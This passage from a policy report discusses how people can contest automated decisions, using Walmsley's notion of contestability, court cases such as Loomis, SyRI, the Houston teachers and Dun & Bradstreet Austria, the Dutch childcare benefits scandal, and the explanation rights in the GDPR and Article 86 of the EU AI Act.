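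For training data, researchers could plant what Shen and colleagues call canaries, unique pieces of text used to find out whether a developer trains on them. They could put invented sentences on web pages marked as off limits to AI companies' crawlers, and later test whether new models recognise them. If fewer models did so after a disclosure law took effect, that would be evidence that developers had changed their conduct, even if the official summaries remained vague.

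Showing that a law caused an improvement is harder. There are only a few frontier developers, and a law usually applies to all of them at once, which leaves no comparison group. Once audits begin in Illinois, auditors could examine a developer's products in random order. Investigators who do not know which products have been audited so far could then search samples of records from every product for incidents. If the audited products had fewer incidents per hour of use, the audits probably helped. The comparison would understate the benefit if a developer learned from its first audit and fixed all its products.

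## Whether people can use disclosed information to contest a decision

An audit can show how often a system fails, but someone the system has wronged usually wants to challenge one decision and have it corrected. Walmsley (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* that a system can let people contest its decisions even when nobody can fully explain how it works.

### Contesting without understanding the system

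Walmsley separates "outward" from "functional" transparency. An organisation can achieve outward transparency simply by being honest about why it built a system, what the system can do and whether customers are talking to a machine. Functional transparency concerns the system's inner workings, and machine learning can make it difficult or impossible. Insisting on it could also defeat the purpose of machine learning, which is often to find patterns that people had missed.

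Where functional transparency can't be achieved, Walmsley tentatively suggests designing and using systems so that people can contest their outputs. A person can show that a conclusion is false without knowing how the system reached it. Maureen, the Dutch student, could have explained her missing belongings without seeing the scoring formula, but only if DUO had asked for her side before it cut her grant.

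Walmsley describes three ways to make a system contestable. A person can review each decision, treating the system's output as one piece of evidence alongside the affected person's objections. Developers can ask users during development whether the results seem accurate and fair. The system can also learn from challenges, much as a music service learns from the songs a listener dislikes.

Walmsley admits that reviewers can be slow and have biases of their own. The comparison with music is also limited, because a listener and a music service both want better recommendations, while a defendant and the state want different things. A defendant would always say the risk score was too high. Walmsley therefore suggests feeding back facts such as how often parole boards override the score.

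Another problem with learning from challenges is that a system can improve most for the people who were already best at complaining. Suppose it wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two districts, and 40 appeal successfully in the first but only 10 in the second. If the system counts only successfully appealed refusals as mistakes, it will seem to make four times as many mistakes in the first district and will improve most there.

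### How much a person needs to know

The information people need depends on what they want to object to:

| Objection | What the person needs |
|---|---|
| The facts about me are wrong | The data the system used |
| The facts are right, but the conclusion is wrong | The conclusion and the main reasons for it |
| The system miscalculated my score | The formula, or an expert who can check it |
| The system treats people like me worse | Results for different groups |
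| Nobody should use this system | Its purpose, legal basis and safeguards |

People also need to know that there is something to object to, which most DUO students did not.

Walmsley acknowledges that discrimination is hard to confirm from a single decision. His proposal is therefore most useful for contesting factual mistakes and least useful for contesting discrimination, unless people can combine their cases or get figures for whole groups.

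The burden of proof also matters, because withholding information weakens an agency's case when the agency has to justify its decision, but protects the agency when the affected person has to prove a mistake.

### Four disputes over secret systems

Two American and two Dutch cases show how differently forums can respond when people challenge a system they cannot inspect:

| Case | What the challengers could see | What the forum could do | Result |
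|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Loomis* | His answers and scores, but not the weights | Order a new sentence | The sentence stood, but future reports had to carry warnings |
| Houston teachers | Their scores and a general description of the method | Stop the district from using the scores | The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify |
| SyRI | The law, but not the risk model | Set the law aside | The law lost its force |
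| Childcare benefits | Parts of their files, with many pages blacked out | Courts could reverse decisions; parliament could force out the government | Parents mostly lost in court for years, then won compensation through politics |

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges in Wisconsin after police linked him to a drive-by shooting. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS would not disclose how it weighted the factors behind the scores, and Loomis argued that this denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment by the courts.

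In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis, who had challenged the use of a COMPAS risk score in his sentencing. It held that he could check his answers to the questionnaire and the public records behind the score, and it accepted the trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. It also said that judges must not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The court required reports containing the scores to warn judges that the weights were secret and that some studies had questioned how the scores treated minority offenders.

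Loomis could therefore have corrected a false answer but could not have shown how much it had affected his score. Similarly, a judge who reads the warnings learns that a score may be unreliable but not how far to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

The Houston teachers had more success contesting decisions. Their school district rated them with software that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it used low ratings as a reason to end teachers' employment. The software company treated its method as a trade secret. The district also said that correcting one teacher's score would mean recalculating everyone's, which would be expensive and could change other teachers' scores.

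In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He added that if the secrecy was incompatible with due process, the proper remedy was to end the policy without forcing the company to reveal its secrets. He rejected the teachers' other claims, including that using the scores was irrational. The district settled before trial, and no court decided whether any teacher's score was wrong.

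SyRI combined records from many Dutch government bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government refused to reveal the risk model, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. Civil society groups and a trade union challenged the law behind the system without having to find someone SyRI had wrongly flagged.

The District Court of The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the SyRI law violated the right to private life. The government had not given the judges enough information to verify its account of how SyRI worked, and people had no reliable way to learn that the system had flagged them. The court therefore could not tell whether the safeguards were adequate or whether the system discriminated, and it counted this against the government. The judges in *Loomis* also lacked information, but the defendant bore the consequences in that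 case.

### Who exposed the childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and often demanded several years' benefits back over small mistakes. From 2013 it also used a self-learning model to pick out risky applications, with Dutch nationality as one of the factors. Most parents did not know the model existed.

The scandal became public mainly because a few people kept asking about individual cases. In 2014 the authority stopped payments to about 300 parents who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, took up their cases and found that the authority was withholding documents from the courts. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of these parents in 2017. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws then obtained internal documents,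 and two members of parliament, Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt, repeatedly asked questions about the matter.

The authority's own staff had some of the most important information. In 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. A parliamentary inquiry that December called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

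Better explanations might have helped some parents, but they would not have removed the rule that a family could lose its whole benefit over a small unpaid contribution. The country's highest administrative court upheld that rule until October 2019, so parents could understand the reason for a decision, challenge it and still lose. The data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful only in 2020, long after the first parents had gone to court.

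### The right to an explanation in EU law

EU law now makes it harder for a company to answer such challenges by citing a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a phone company had refused a woman known as CK a mobile contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

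An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough information. The company disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had already complied. CK went back to court, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what she was entitled to know.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice held that this is a right to an explanation, because people can't properly contest a decision they don't understand. A company must explain in clear language how it actually used someone's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

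For a credit score, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so the company would still choose which changes to mention.

CK's experience shows why people may also need to check an explanation. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to give CK the formula, the value it had assigned to each fact about her, and scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. With this information, she could have tested whether the explanation was true. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list as a general minimum, but it said Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the score it sent her and the one it used against her.

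A company that wants to withhold a trade secret, or information about other people, must show it to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also prevents countries from excluding trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule, as Austrian law had done. Under this procedure, a judge can examine a formula that the person affected never sees. A judge had no such opportunity in *Loomis*. But CK may still have to rely on the judge to notice a mistake that she would have spotted.

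### How courts have applied the right

A German court soon used the ruling against SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit agency. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a bank refused a man a 5,000-euro loan in 2018. SCHUFA had given him a score of 85.96%, which the bank took as a sign of greatly increased risk, although he had no record of missed payments. In 2020, the regulator accepted SCHUFA's general description of its scoring.

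In November 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden disagreed, ruling that SCHUFA must say which facts produced the man's score, rank them by influence and explain how changing them would have altered the result. SCHUFA can keep the formula secret, though the judges found its case for secrecy less convincing because it had already announced a simpler score, based on 12 criteria, that people could calculate themselves. The court ordered the regulator to act but let it choose how, and allowed an appeal. The man won a better explanation more than seven years after the bank had refused him, but nobody ordered the bank to reconsider the loan.

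According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, a court rejected a credit agency's claim that it made no automated decisions, because other companies relied heavily on its scores. Another Austrian decision, published by the privacy group noyb (2025), went further and found that an agency violated a man's rights both by scoring him automatically and by failing to explain the score.

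In June 2026, however, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned an order to explain a man's credit score. A mail-order company had looked up the score in 2019, and a bad score could lead it to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The court held that this possibility was not enough, and that the lower court had not established that the company actually made such a decision about him. The judges relied on the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling about SCHUFA and did not cite the Dun & Bradstreet case.

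This requirement is hard to meet in practice, because a shop may leave out the option to pay by invoice without telling the customer that it has refused them or why. The customer then has to prove that a score caused the refusal before getting the information that would help to prove it. Under the GDPR, people can ask a credit agency who received their data and then ask the shop how it used the data, but this adds more requests before they can begin to contest the score. The man in this case first asked for his information in April 2021, and more than five years later the courts still had not settled whether he was entitled to an explanation.

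### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, including scores that largely determine what somebody else decides. It may not help when an official gives the score some weight but makes up their own mind. The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right under the AI Act that can cover such cases. If an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

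Article 86 does not itself give anyone a right to have the decision reviewed or reversed. AlgoSoc argues that the article's practical effect may be limited because it covers only high-risk systems and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation.

The right in Article 86 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. But in July the European Union postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. These rules will not apply to areas such as employment, education and essential services until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Legislators left Article 86 unchanged, so the right formally exists, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it before the classification rules apply.

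The Act exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits agency with an unchanged system might therefore argue that it does not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86 until then.

### What led to correction

The Houston teachers and the groups that challenged SyRI won without forcing anyone to publish a formula. This supports Walmsley's view that people can contest a system they do not understand. In both cases, the judges treated secrecy as a reason to doubt the system. The challengers also had support from organisations, a legal right that the secrecy threatened, and a court that could end the practice.

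The court in Loomis's case could have ordered a new sentence, but it thought that he had enough information and that the score had not affected the original one. The Dutch parents also had lawyers and access to courts, but for years the judges accepted the tax authority's strict reading of the law. The parents needed journalists and members of parliament to change how the government treated them.

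Stopping a system takes less information than compensating the people it harmed. The judges in the Dutch SyRI case could set the law aside without knowing whom the system had wrongly flagged. Compensating the parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal meant going through individual files to establish what the tax authority had done to each family.

These cases can't show how often contesting works, because they are famous partly for how far the challengers got. If 1,000 people receive a wrong decision, 50 contest it and 40 win, 80% of the challenges succeed but 96% of the mistakes remain. The cases also differ in country, law, type of decision and the importance of the score, and four cases are too few to tell which difference decided the outcome.

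An agency could test whether detailed explanations help people contest wrong decisions by randomly giving some people one and others the legal minimum. Independent reviewers would re-examine a sample of decisions from both groups, including uncontested ones. If the detailed explanations helped, people who received them would get a larger share of the wrong decisions about them reversed.

Even a clear court victory may correct only the system in dispute. DUO kept using its risk profile for more than three years after the SyRI judgment.
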